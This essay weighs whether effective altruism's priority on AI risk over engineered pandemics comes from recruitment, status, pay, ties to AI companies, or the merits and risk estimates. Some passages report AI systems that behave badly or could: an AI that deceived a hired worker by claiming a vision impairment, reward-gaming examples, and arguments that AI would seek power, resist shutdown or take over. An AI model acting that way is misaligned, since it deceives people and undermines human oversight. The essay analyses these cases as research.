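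People seldom admit to choosing a cause partly for money or excitement, so John's admission is more credible than a denial would have been. But it is one person's account, and people are often wrong about their own motives. John eventually agreed with the commenter that weak recruitment and communication in biosecurity were probably the biggest factor, so the post supports the claim about rewards only as the second most important cause. Neither of these two causes has much to do with whether AI is more dangerous than pandemics.

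### Interest and skills

The most obvious attraction of AI work is intellectual pleasure. Matthews now describes having feared in 2015 that the movement was being "nerdsniped", meaning that a fascinating problem had distracted clever people from more useful work. If this happened, we would expect effective altruists to prefer problems they can puzzle over at a desk, which would put biosecurity at a disadvantage. Biology is as interesting as computer science, but much of the practical work of preparing for a pandemic is making and storing respirators and getting them to essential workers. Someone who enjoys abstract problems may have more fun asking how a machine could learn what people value.

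John's comment is direct evidence that this affected at least one person. There is little other evidence. The movement's early enthusiasm for bed nets is evidence against a general preference for intellectually exciting problems, since distributing nets is no more exciting than distributing masks.

Skill fit is easier to study because people can report what they know more reliably than why they chose a cause. If skill fit matters, more people from a group with many computer scientists and few biologists should go into AI. Reports on the EA Survey have listed computer science among the most common subjects members studied and biology as less common. This fits Matthews's explanation, but students who already worry about AI may also choose computer science to work on it. Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing computer scientists and biologists who joined at the same time and are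 equally involved.

Skills may also affect what people do more than what they believe. In *Why focus on AI?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter noted that the 2011 survey was one of several in which the site's readers rated engineered pandemics as the more likely catastrophe. Another said that many of these readers had skills or interests in computer science, so working on AI was "much less of a reach" than learning biology. A programmer who thinks pandemics are more likely might still work on AI because that is where a programmer can help. This could explain the number of people in AI safety even if nobody misjudged the risks.

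Defenders are right that this can be a sound reason. People usually achieve more in work they are good at, and a good programmer might be a mediocre virologist. But if effective altruists recruit mostly programmers, each of them can sensibly choose AI while biosecurity is left short of people. The movement could correct this by recruiting more biologists. It could also persuade some of its generalists to switch, if John is right that the people biosecurity needs most do not have to know any biology.

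Ryan Carey (2015) raised a different objection in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, complaining that critics called people who worried about AI uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. Carey described the leading figures as a healthy mixture. Bostrom was a philosopher, Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before deciding that it was dangerous, and Stuart Russell was already an established AI professor when he began to take the danger seriously.

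These examples weaken the suggestion that computer scientists invented the concern to flatter themselves. An AI engineer who wanted to feel good about an ordinary job would be unlikely to choose a theory that implies the job might help destroy humanity. But Carey's examples are a few prominent people, whereas Matthews was describing a whole community. An argument that a philosopher developed for good reasons can still spread fastest among programmers because they like its practical conclusions.

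### Status, careers and pay

The effect of status depends on whose respect a person wants. In 2015, worrying about AI could make someone look foolish to most people but earn them respect on LessWrong. It was already fashionable at the Google conference, where the AI panel featured Elon Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI. Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" there, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Alexander thought it got special billing more because famous people were speaking than because of its subject. But attracting famous speakers is one way a cause gains status. Young people who came to hear Musk would have learned that important people worried about AI, and there was no comparable panel on pandemics.

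Some evidence suggests that leaders' esteem later favoured AI too. In 2019, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism circulated a draft system for scoring people who attended its conferences. According to someone who obtained a copy, it gave the highest scores for a person's field to those working on AI or for effective altruist organisations, and low scores to those working on poverty or climate change. The Centre dropped the proposal. Published descriptions of it do not mention biosecurity, so the draft is better evidence that AI had high status than that pandemics had low status. One member of a large AI safety community has described feeling a lot of pressure to switch from other causes. This person thought most of the pressure was unintentional and came from being surrounded by people who worked on AI.

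Transferable skills give people another reason to prefer AI, especially early in their careers. A young person who is unsure which cause matters most can learn machine learning, work on AI safety for a few years and later use the same skills in many other jobs. Experience of stockpiling masks for a catastrophic pandemic may be useful in fewer other jobs. Choosing transferable skills need not be selfish. John urged junior effective altruists to build skills outside the movement, at organisations with excellent managers, so that they would be more useful when they came back. Many people who followed this advice would probably join technology companies, though others could train at drug companies or public health agencies. Nobody seems to have measured how often effective altruists chose AI because it kept their options open.

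Pay probably had little to do with the movement's early interest in AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at only about $1 million each. The field was so small that Alexander joked that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to a friend's weekly dinner parties, where the table seated six. Programmers who left large technology companies for MIRI before about 2015 would normally have taken a pay cut and given up a recognised career for an obscure one, so they were presumably not doing it for money or the respect of their former colleagues.

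That changed as AI became a large industry. The timing fits the claim about pay better than it fits a founder effect, because Open Philanthropy's grants shifted much further toward AI after 2021. But better AI systems raised pay in the field and also made predictions of dangerous AI more believable. People who defend prioritizing AI would expect effective altruists to move toward it in those years whatever the jobs paid, so the timing doesn't show how many moved for the money.

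Salaries also explain where people work better than they explain where donors give, since a philanthropist earns nothing extra by funding AI safety. Pay could still affect grants indirectly. If talented people go into AI, funders will receive more good AI proposals and may be unable to spend their whole biosecurity budget. This is consistent with John's report that biosecurity had money but lacked people to lead projects.

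Even within AI, safety jobs do not necessarily pay the best. Some people who trained for safety research have complained that the jobs were scarce or badly paid, and that colleagues ended up helping to build more capable AI systems instead. For those colleagues, money may have been a reason to leave the work that effective altruists wanted done.

### Opinions in a field with few experts

*Why focus on AI?*, written by someone who was not personally worried about AI, proposes three possible reasons for the attention it received, none of which depends on how dangerous AI is. First, little was known about AGI, so people could share opinions without soon feeling ignorant, whereas a similar conversation about pandemics would soon require knowledge of virology and epidemiology. Second, it suggests that people argue most for claims that others doubt. Hardly anyone denies that pandemics happen, but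 a believer in AI risk could always find a sceptic to argue with. Third, a community that talks about a subject gets better at discussing it and finds more to say, which leads to more talk.

The author presented these as guesses, without data. They more plausibly explain what effective altruists talk about than what they spend money on. The point about expertise also applies mostly to the early years. AI safety now has specialists and a technical literature that can make an amateur feel ignorant, yet effective altruists have become more interested in it. The conversation may have kept growing because it had already produced friendships, arguments and reading lists, which made it easier to join for people who would have been too shy to start it.

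Some replies in the same discussion gave reasons based on the danger itself. One commenter argued that AI risk was neglected, adding that a significant share of the world's AI risk researchers belonged to the LessWrong community. Another compared AI to a bear coming down a mountain toward a hiker, and other risks to a boulder, because the hiker can step out of the boulder's path but the bear can change course. This is a reason to fear AI more than a natural disease, but a weaker reason to fear it more than engineered pandemics, because a person planning to release a pathogen can also adapt.

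### Secrecy and the extinction case

The commenter who answered John was probably right that secrecy has kept people out of biosecurity. Newcomers to AI safety can read its arguments online, but newcomers to biosecurity often have to take the word of senior people, who may disagree about what is safe to discuss. An organiser of one effective altruist group reported that members, including biologists and engineers who would suit the field, dismiss it because they cannot see what worries specialists. One sceptical philosopher wrote that senior people in the movement refused to explain the threat in detail, and that one of them understood why the philosopher remained unconvinced.

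Secrecy is a social explanation, but unlike Matthews's, it doesn't assume that people are drawn to AI by excitement, prestige or pay. It may also have a perverse effect, because the more dangerous a piece of information is, the less specialists can use it to persuade anyone. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether specialists are withholding a strong case or have only a weak one. Some of the secrecy may be unnecessary. A biosecurity grantmaker has acknowledged that the field could be more open about many things that pose no danger, such as how funders compare strategies.

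The remaining explanation is that people doubt a pandemic could kill everyone. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, an EA Forum discussion from November 2023, one person could easily imagine a virus killing half the world's population but struggled to imagine one reaching every bunker, remote village and Antarctic base. A longtermist who agrees has a reason other than pay or status to prefer AI. This view may be more common because specialists are reluctant to describe in public how a pandemic might kill everyone.

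This can explain AI's lead only to the extent that effective altruists still care mainly about extinction. Another participant in the same discussion had come to prefer the term "global catastrophic risk" to "longtermism", partly because AI seemed likely to arrive sooner. Anyone who worries about disasters in their own lifetime would also care enormously about a pandemic that killed half of humanity, so they would need another reason to put AI first, such as believing that an AI disaster is much more likely.

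## The claim that closeness to AI companies set the priority

Many leading effective altruists know people at AI companies, and some have worked for these companies, invested in them or married people who work there. Some critics think these ties explain why the movement worries about AI as much as it does. This explanation is separate from interest or pay, which can lead a programmer to choose AI without knowing anyone at an AI company.

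In a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement had gained "alarming levels of influence" in Silicon Valley. Gebru argued that its ideas were driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, accuses the people building AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

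In October 2023, Politico extended the criticism to Washington, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading on AI legislation under then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had one of these fellows. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. The critics Politico cited feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

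AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has published the fullest argument about why companies might like longtermism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that longtermism "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". By this argument, profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody will care about them if it escapes. Worrying about superintelligence therefore loses a company nothing today, whereas rules against discrimination or manipulation could cost it money immediately.

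This is a plausible reason for a company to prefer talk of extinction to talk of discrimination. It doesn't explain a preference for AI over pandemics, because talk of engineered pandemics doesn't threaten AI companies' business models either. A company that only wanted effective altruists to leave it alone should welcome their working on pandemics. To explain why AI took priority over biosecurity, the argument would need to show that companies gain something when people worry about AI in particular. They might gain a reputation for building powerful products, for example, or rules that hurt their rivals.

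Some of the AI industry makes this last accusation itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers". These groups accuse them of slowing American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has replied that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. AlgorithmWatch thinks the movement's worries spare AI companies from regulation, while the companies' political allies think those worries encourage too much of it. Both could be right if only Anthropic benefits, but then the claim is more about closeness to one company than to the industry.

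The fellowships are also weak evidence that companies set the movement's priorities, because a philanthropic funder that already worried about AI paid for staff who might persuade the government to worry too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows and received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. One fellow supported export controls on advanced chips, which limit what Nvidia can sell abroad. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, still calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders.

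### A grant to OpenAI

The best-documented tie is a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in March 2017 why it had recommended the grant. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this partnership than by what OpenAI would do with the money. It wanted a say in how a leading AI developer handled safety, and it hoped to learn about the field, meet top researchers and make safety work more respectable. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risks.

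Near the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". This doesn't show that Amodei and Christiano recommended their own employer, and the funder also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. But it was taking advice about AI from people with close ties to both the grantee and its own executive director.

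This conflict of interest is relevant mostly to which AI organisation got the money. Amodei's friendship could have been the reason $30 million didn't go to DeepMind or a university, without any of it coming from biosecurity. The grant also makes up only part of the gap between the two causes. Cremer and Kemp's count of Open Philanthropy's AI grants through 2021 presumably includes it, and removing it would lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity money from about 2.0 to about 1.7.

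Outsiders can't easily make the same check on later grants. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 the organisation generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of its past disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether its AI grants involve friendships more often than its biosecurity grants do.

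### Anthropic and the movement

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic. Fortune reporters Mathews and Goldman (2025) write in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky, now her husband, joined the company in January 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the dangers of increasingly powerful models.

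The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among Anthropic's early investors. The people who pay for much of the movement's AI work have therefore also put money into an AI company. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor to AI safety, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

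Some of the ties are older and more personal. The Amodeis began giving to charity through GiveWell in their twenties. Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's models, was formerly married to William MacAskill.

Anthropic's leaders play down the company's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei has told an interviewer that she is no expert on effective altruism, doesn't identify with the term and finds it a bit outdated. Askell has said that she has met effective altruists at the company, but that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Some effective altruists thought these answers were not fully candid. Others found the distance sensible, since Bankman-Fried had used the movement to promote himself and badly damaged it when his company failed. The statements are weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff think, because people can drop a label and keep the beliefs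 that went with it. They do count slightly against the idea that the company has been courting the movement, because a company doing so would be unlikely to distance itself in public.

### Which came first

If AI companies gave effective altruists their priority, the companies' influence should have come before the priority. The dates mostly show the opposite.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the institute that later becomes MIRI |
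| About 2010 | Karnofsky, already a friend of Daniela Amodei, meets Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy is funding work on AI risk; OpenAI is founded |
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours ranks AI first |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends its grant to OpenAI |
| 2020–2021 | The Amodeis and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic |
| 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic |

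Concern about AI also helped create some of the companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the writing that inspires today's "doomers" also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. At the 2015 conference that alarmed Dylan Matthews, he talked to Askell, then a philosophy doctoral student, and Chris Olah, then at Google. Olah co-founded Anthropic about five years later. Askell was not yet working full-time on AI safety, but she was already spending time with people who worried about it.

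This is close to what Gebru alleged. If the movement's fears drove the race to build AI, then its ties to AI companies are largely an effect of those fears. One effective altruist has suggested that early AI safety work may have made the race start sooner and run faster, but admitted they had not studied the history. That would be a serious charge against the movement, perhaps more serious than the charge that industry set its priorities, but it is a different one, and it gives no reason to think that effective altruists were wrong about how dangerous AI is.

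OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, so the grant did less to create OpenAI than its size suggests. Someone who later went through the correspondence thought that without the grant, OpenAI would only have had to raise money sooner. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy, which had already made AI risk one of its focus areas, replied by proposing a wider partnership.

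This argument from dates shows that people worried about AI before they had ties to these companies, but not that they ranked AI above pandemics. The Berkman Klein Center's short profile *Holden Karnofsky* describes Open Philanthropy as one of the largest funders of both AI risk reduction and biosecurity since 2015. 80,000 Hours provides better evidence on the ranking, because it already ranked AI first before the OpenAI grant and well before Anthropic existed.

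The second gap is that a friendship can predate the company. Moskovitz has thanked Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with the two donors, and he thinks other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned AI to them. So a friend who later became president of an AI company played a small part in how the largest donors came to fund AI safety. But she didn't represent any AI company in 2010. Karnofsky also led the donors to farm animal welfare, and his interest in that cause can be explained without such a friendship. He took several more years to be persuaded about AI, and until then he put biosecurity first.

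### What could keep the priority in place

Even if ties to AI companies did not make AI a priority, they could have helped keep it one. Anthropic was growing in the years when Open Philanthropy's grants shifted further towards AI, but as with the argument about pay, the timing is equally consistent with Open Philanthropy responding to better AI systems.

Jobs are one way that closeness to AI companies could have set effective altruists' priorities. Critics on the movement's own forum complain that 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs at Anthropic after the company turned to selling models to large customers. Someone who hopes to work there, or whose friends already do, would find it awkward to conclude that pandemics matter more. But friends inside a company can also tell an effective altruist how capable its systems are becoming, which is a good reason to take AI more seriously. The same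 conversation could supply both evidence and social pressure, and the people in it might struggle to tell which had persuaded them.

Access has a similar effect. A seat on OpenAI's board was useful to Open Philanthropy only as long as AI remained important, and a funder that has spent years getting close to AI developers would waste much of that effort by turning to vaccines. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, has written that many of the movement's institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence. If she is right, closeness to AI companies leads funders to favour research and quiet policy work over protest, but it doesn't obviously make them less willing to fund biosecurity.

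Karnofsky's finances show why it is hard to infer motives from financial ties. He has acknowledged a conflict of interest that "isn't going away", because his wife holds shares in Anthropic. One member of the movement guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development stopped. But Karnofsky has said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of those shares. He could still be swayed by money without noticing, but these would be strange things to say if his concern about AI were a cover for financial interest.

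Donations may matter more in future. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges together worth about $21 billion, roughly twenty times what Coefficient Giving spent on all causes in 2025. That estimate left out talks that would nearly double Anthropic's valuation, to $350 billion. Other employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions more, and the company says it will match them.

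Charities are already preparing for donations from AI company staff. One adviser has told them to become "legibly excellent", so that the evaluators and donors whom those staff already trust will recommend them. This could strengthen the priority given to AI even if no donor asks for it. An organisation that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to publish an argument that AI safety money achieves little. It would have even more reason not to argue that Anthropic makes the danger worse, so the threat to honest criticism of the company seems greater than the threat to biosecurity.

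The donors might also never give the money, or might give it to causes other than AI. One sceptic on the movement's forum noted that people rarely keep such pledges, and estimated a 50% chance that Dario Amodei would give away less than $1 billion by June 2027. Another member expected a substantial fraction of the donations to go to other causes, since many of the donors had pledged to give to charity before AI became their focus.

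### Biosecurity's neighbours

People who work on pandemics have institutional ties too, though mostly to universities, health agencies and defence laboratories. These ties can also shape careers and priorities. Jason Matheny, who had worked on biodefence, later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. Two of Horizon's senior staff came from the Georgetown centre, and Matheny sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. In 2023 he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls. Someone with his background might have used this network to promote biosecurity, but it became an important network for AI.

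The main difference is that health agencies, unlike AI companies, don't issue shares, so a biosecurity specialist who befriends an official may gain a job or a chance to make their case, but won't get rich enough from the connection to fund the whole field.

Part of this contrast comes from where the research happens. OpenAI made the breakthrough behind GPT, its family of language models. Transformer notes that a university could in theory have done so, since less than a decade ago training such a model took only a handful of specialised chips. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that safety researchers would need to be near companies if industry became more important than universities. A funder that worried about AI for good reasons would have formed many of the same relationships as one that the companies had captured.

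Donations to biosecurity by investors in AI companies are therefore more informative than those investors' personal connections. Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund biosecurity as well as AI safety. A VentureBeat article on the debate in Washington describes technology billionaires' spending on AI security as especially strong "in the biosecurity space". If these donors had favoured AI only to protect their investments, they would have had little reason to fund biosecurity work.

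A subtler version of the claim remains plausible, because AI companies have their own reasons to worry about pandemics. If one of their models helped someone build a biological weapon, the company could face blame and strict regulation. Testing whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens could therefore serve both the public and the company. Respirators and ultraviolet lighting are harder to explain this way, since they would help in any pandemic, including one that didn't involve AI.

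The pledges from Anthropic's founders and staff could provide a better test, because these donors will be choosing between causes with their own money. If they give a large share to pandemic defences unconnected with AI, a self-interested explanation will look much weaker. But if they give nearly all of it to AI safety, that will be weak evidence either way, because people who started a company out of fear of AI would be expected to fund AI safety anyway.

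## The reply that AI is the larger risk whatever drew people to it

AI might be more dangerous than an engineered pandemic even if founders, salaries and friendships all pushed effective altruists towards it. People who chose AI for poor reasons would then still be working on the right problem. Defenders of prioritizing AI therefore tend to skip the history and compare how each disaster would unfold, how likely it is, and how much good another person or dollar would do.

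### Dangers with and without a plan

The main argument for putting AI first is that an AI system could have goals of its own and act on them. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act very capably. The second is that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems whose goals match what people want will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use. The fourth is that some of the badly aligned systems will seek power over people. The fifth is that they will end up taking power from humanity as a whole, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe.

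The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could reach its goal if it were switched off. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a small example of an AI deceiving someone to reach a goal. In early 2023, a system that could not solve a visual puzzle designed to block bots hired a person online to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

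A virus has no goals of this kind. It can mutate, but it can't work out that people are making a vaccine and sabotage the factory. It can infect only living things, whereas an AI could attack computer networks, power grids, banks or governments. Survivors of a pandemic could rebuild without opposition, but an AI that had taken over might detect and block each attempt to recover. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's report, similarly contrasts AI with passive risks such as nuclear waste.

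Toby Ord used the same reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), to explain why engineered pandemics worry him more than natural ones. He said that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them, while a weapons designer can aim directly at killing people.

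This also shows a weakness in the contrast with AI, because an engineered pandemic does have a planner behind it. One effective altruist pointed out that an attacker who wanted to kill everyone could prepare a bunker and hunt down the survivors afterwards with ordinary weapons. But very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do would have to survive their own pandemic. Carlsmith argues that an AI could come into conflict with people while pursuing almost any goal, so his argument doesn't depend on such a rare motive.

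Advanced AI would also affect most other risks. Holden Karnofsky made this argument for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He thought AI might speed up the development of other powerful technologies and put them in the hands of terrorists or authoritarian rulers. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years somebody would build AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did not think a catastrophic AI accident was very likely, but he could think of nothing else that was as likely to transform the world so soon and could turn out so well or so badly. If he was right, AI could make engineered pandemics more likely or help people stop them, so anyone who fears pandemics has a reason to care about how AI develops.

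Karnofsky also considered AI risk highly neglected, since it had hardly any specialists, whereas public health was an established field. But most health spending does little to stop an engineered pathogen. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that projects to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe get a relatively small share even of health security funding. Preparing for the worst pandemics was therefore neglected too, though less so than AI safety. AI safety has since grown so much that some people in the movement now think biosecurity is the more neglected of the two.

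### What the estimates count

The most widely cited estimates come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. All three figures cover permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

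Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate of the risk from AI combines two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future. He described such numbers as subjective and did not expect his book to compel readers to accept them. By 2024, he thought neither figure had changed much.

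Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, the pandemic risk would be the larger one. A researcher posting as MichaelA thought even this margin sounded too confident. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also points out that Ord never says exactly which AI disasters he is counting. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI clearly covers a system that seizes control for its own ends, but it may not cover one that serves a dictator or one that makes a terrible mistake while trying to help. If it leaves these out, Ord's total for AI would be higher.

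Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, gave more lopsided figures in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (October 2025), putting existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She gave no end date, so her figures are not strictly comparable with Ord's. She also said that biology was not her field and she was largely deferring to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the funder's biosecurity work. Carlsmith's own estimate for AI was lower. He first put the risk at roughly 5% by 2070, and a year later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

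### Where the next dollar should go

The next dollar may do more good against a smaller risk, because the first few million dollars spent on a problem usually pay for the best projects and later money does less. If we assume for simplicity that each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of a risk, the value of one more dollar is proportional to the size of the risk times its tractability, divided by current spending on it.

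The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are 25% for AI and 2% for biology, which makes AI 12.5 times as large a risk. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI should get the next dollar until it has 12.5 times as much money as biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's ratio in 2024 was about 34 to 6, or 5.6 to one, so the next dollar for AI would do about 2.2 times (12.5 / 5.6) as much good as the next dollar for biosecurity. But if biosecurity were three times as tractable as AI, its next dollar would do about a third more good than AI's.

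This is only an illustration, because one funder's budget is not the whole field's. Governments and other donors also pay for biosecurity, and AI companies pay for some safety research. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 ratio of about 11 to one, the next dollar would do almost the same amount of good in either field.

The answer also depends heavily on whose estimates are used. The table keeps Coefficient Giving's 2024 ratio and assumes the two problems are equally tractable. The first row uses Ord's figures, and the others use the middle and extremes of Cotra's range.

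| Risk from AI and from biology | AI risk divided by biological risk | Value of the next AI dollar, if a biosecurity dollar is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 3.3% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 20% and 3% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| 30% and 1% | 30 | 5.4 |

Someone who accepts Ord's numbers should therefore agree that AI is the larger risk but give the next dollar to biosecurity, unless AI is nearly twice as tractable. Believing that AI is more dangerous can justify ranking it first without justifying such a large gap in funding. To defend the gap, a funder needs figures closer to Cotra's, or a reason to think money achieves more in AI.

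In the post that gives her estimates, Cotra recommended that many generalists (people good at running projects, research or writing) move from AI to biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, such as stockpiling protective equipment. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. In the terms of the example, she was saying that biosecurity's higher tractability could outweigh AI's remaining lead, at least for people with these skills.

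Others have given similar advice. In *julianhazell's quick takes*, Julian Hazell agreed with Cotra, though he admitted that he had not thought about it much either. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, Tyler John recommended that the next few capable organisers choose biosecurity. Cotra worked on AI herself and was encouraging people to leave it, which is mild evidence against the idea that people inside the movement praise AI work whatever the facts.

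*A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, which treats risk and tractability as separate terms, discusses an earlier post's claim that even most longtermists with a background in biology should work on AI. The post argued that AI was a far larger risk and that the field needed such a wide range of skills that almost anyone could contribute. The most popular reply accepted that AI was the larger risk but said that many individuals could achieve much more elsewhere. People who agreed about the risk could therefore still disagree about whether a biologist should work on AI.

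The forecaster Eli Lifland raised another objection to Cotra's comparison, that percentages of existential risk leave out other things AI work might affect, such as whether a small group uses AI to seize power and how good the future is if humanity survives. He also favoured working on whatever will most determine the future, particularly if it may arrive soon. Cotra replied that these were good reasons to work on AI for someone who cared about them and had suitable skills, but that most generalists in AI were working on takeover or ordinary misuse, which she thought fairly comparable with biology.

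### Pathogens that AI helps to make or use

The percentages also depend on whether disasters involving both AI and biology count as AI risks or biological ones. Cotra guessed that Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% included a terrorist releasing a virus after asking an AI model how to make it more lethal, as well as accidents with pathogens that people had designed using AI. But she thought it left out an AI releasing a pathogen while trying to take over the world, which would count as an AI risk.

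Respirators and early detection could help whether or not an AI was behind a pandemic, so the figures slightly understate the value of biosecurity. If, for illustration, an AI would use pathogens in a fifth of the takeovers that make up the 25%, biosecurity would be relevant to those 5 percentage points as well as its own 2, and the ratio between the risks that each field addresses would fall from 12.5 to about 3.6. At Coefficient Giving's spending ratio, that would favor spending the next dollar on biosecurity. This calculation is probably too generous to biosecurity, though, because an AI that could not use a pathogen might find another weapon. Cotra herself doubted that the effect was very large, because biological weapons are only one route to a takeover.

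Some AI safety work also reduces biological risk. If engineers stop a model from explaining how to build a biological weapon, they lower the 1–3% without stockpiling masks. How much this matters depends on how much the models can help. On one test of the practical knowledge needed to fix failed virology experiments, experts scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI models of 2025 scored about 45%. But passing a test is much easier than making and spreading a pathogen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence, partly because nobody has yet carried out an attack with AI's help.

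### Thorstad on AI

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who used to work at an Oxford research institute with close ties to effective altruism, doubts the high estimates for both risks. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people who warn of AI risk move too quickly from the claim that power would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI would seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the fear of extinction, they must show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

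He accepts that AI systems often learn the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and he thinks a language model trained on much of what people have written is far less likely to make such a crude mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

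Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to seek power. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward. They take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way. They prove that at least as many shuffles favour moving towards a larger set of reachable states as favour moving towards a smaller one. A shut-down agent can't reach any other state, so most shuffles favour staying switched on.

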